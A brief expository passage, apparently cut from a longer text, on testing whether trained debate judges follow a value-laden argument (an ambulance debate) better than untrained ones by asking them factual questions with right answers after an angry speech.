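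Most debates about values also contain some facts. After the ambulance debate, researchers could ask the judges which group would wait longer, by how many minutes, and on how many calls. These questions have right answers. If trained judges answer more of them correctly after an angry speech than untrained judges do, the trained judges have followed the argument better, whichever way they vote.
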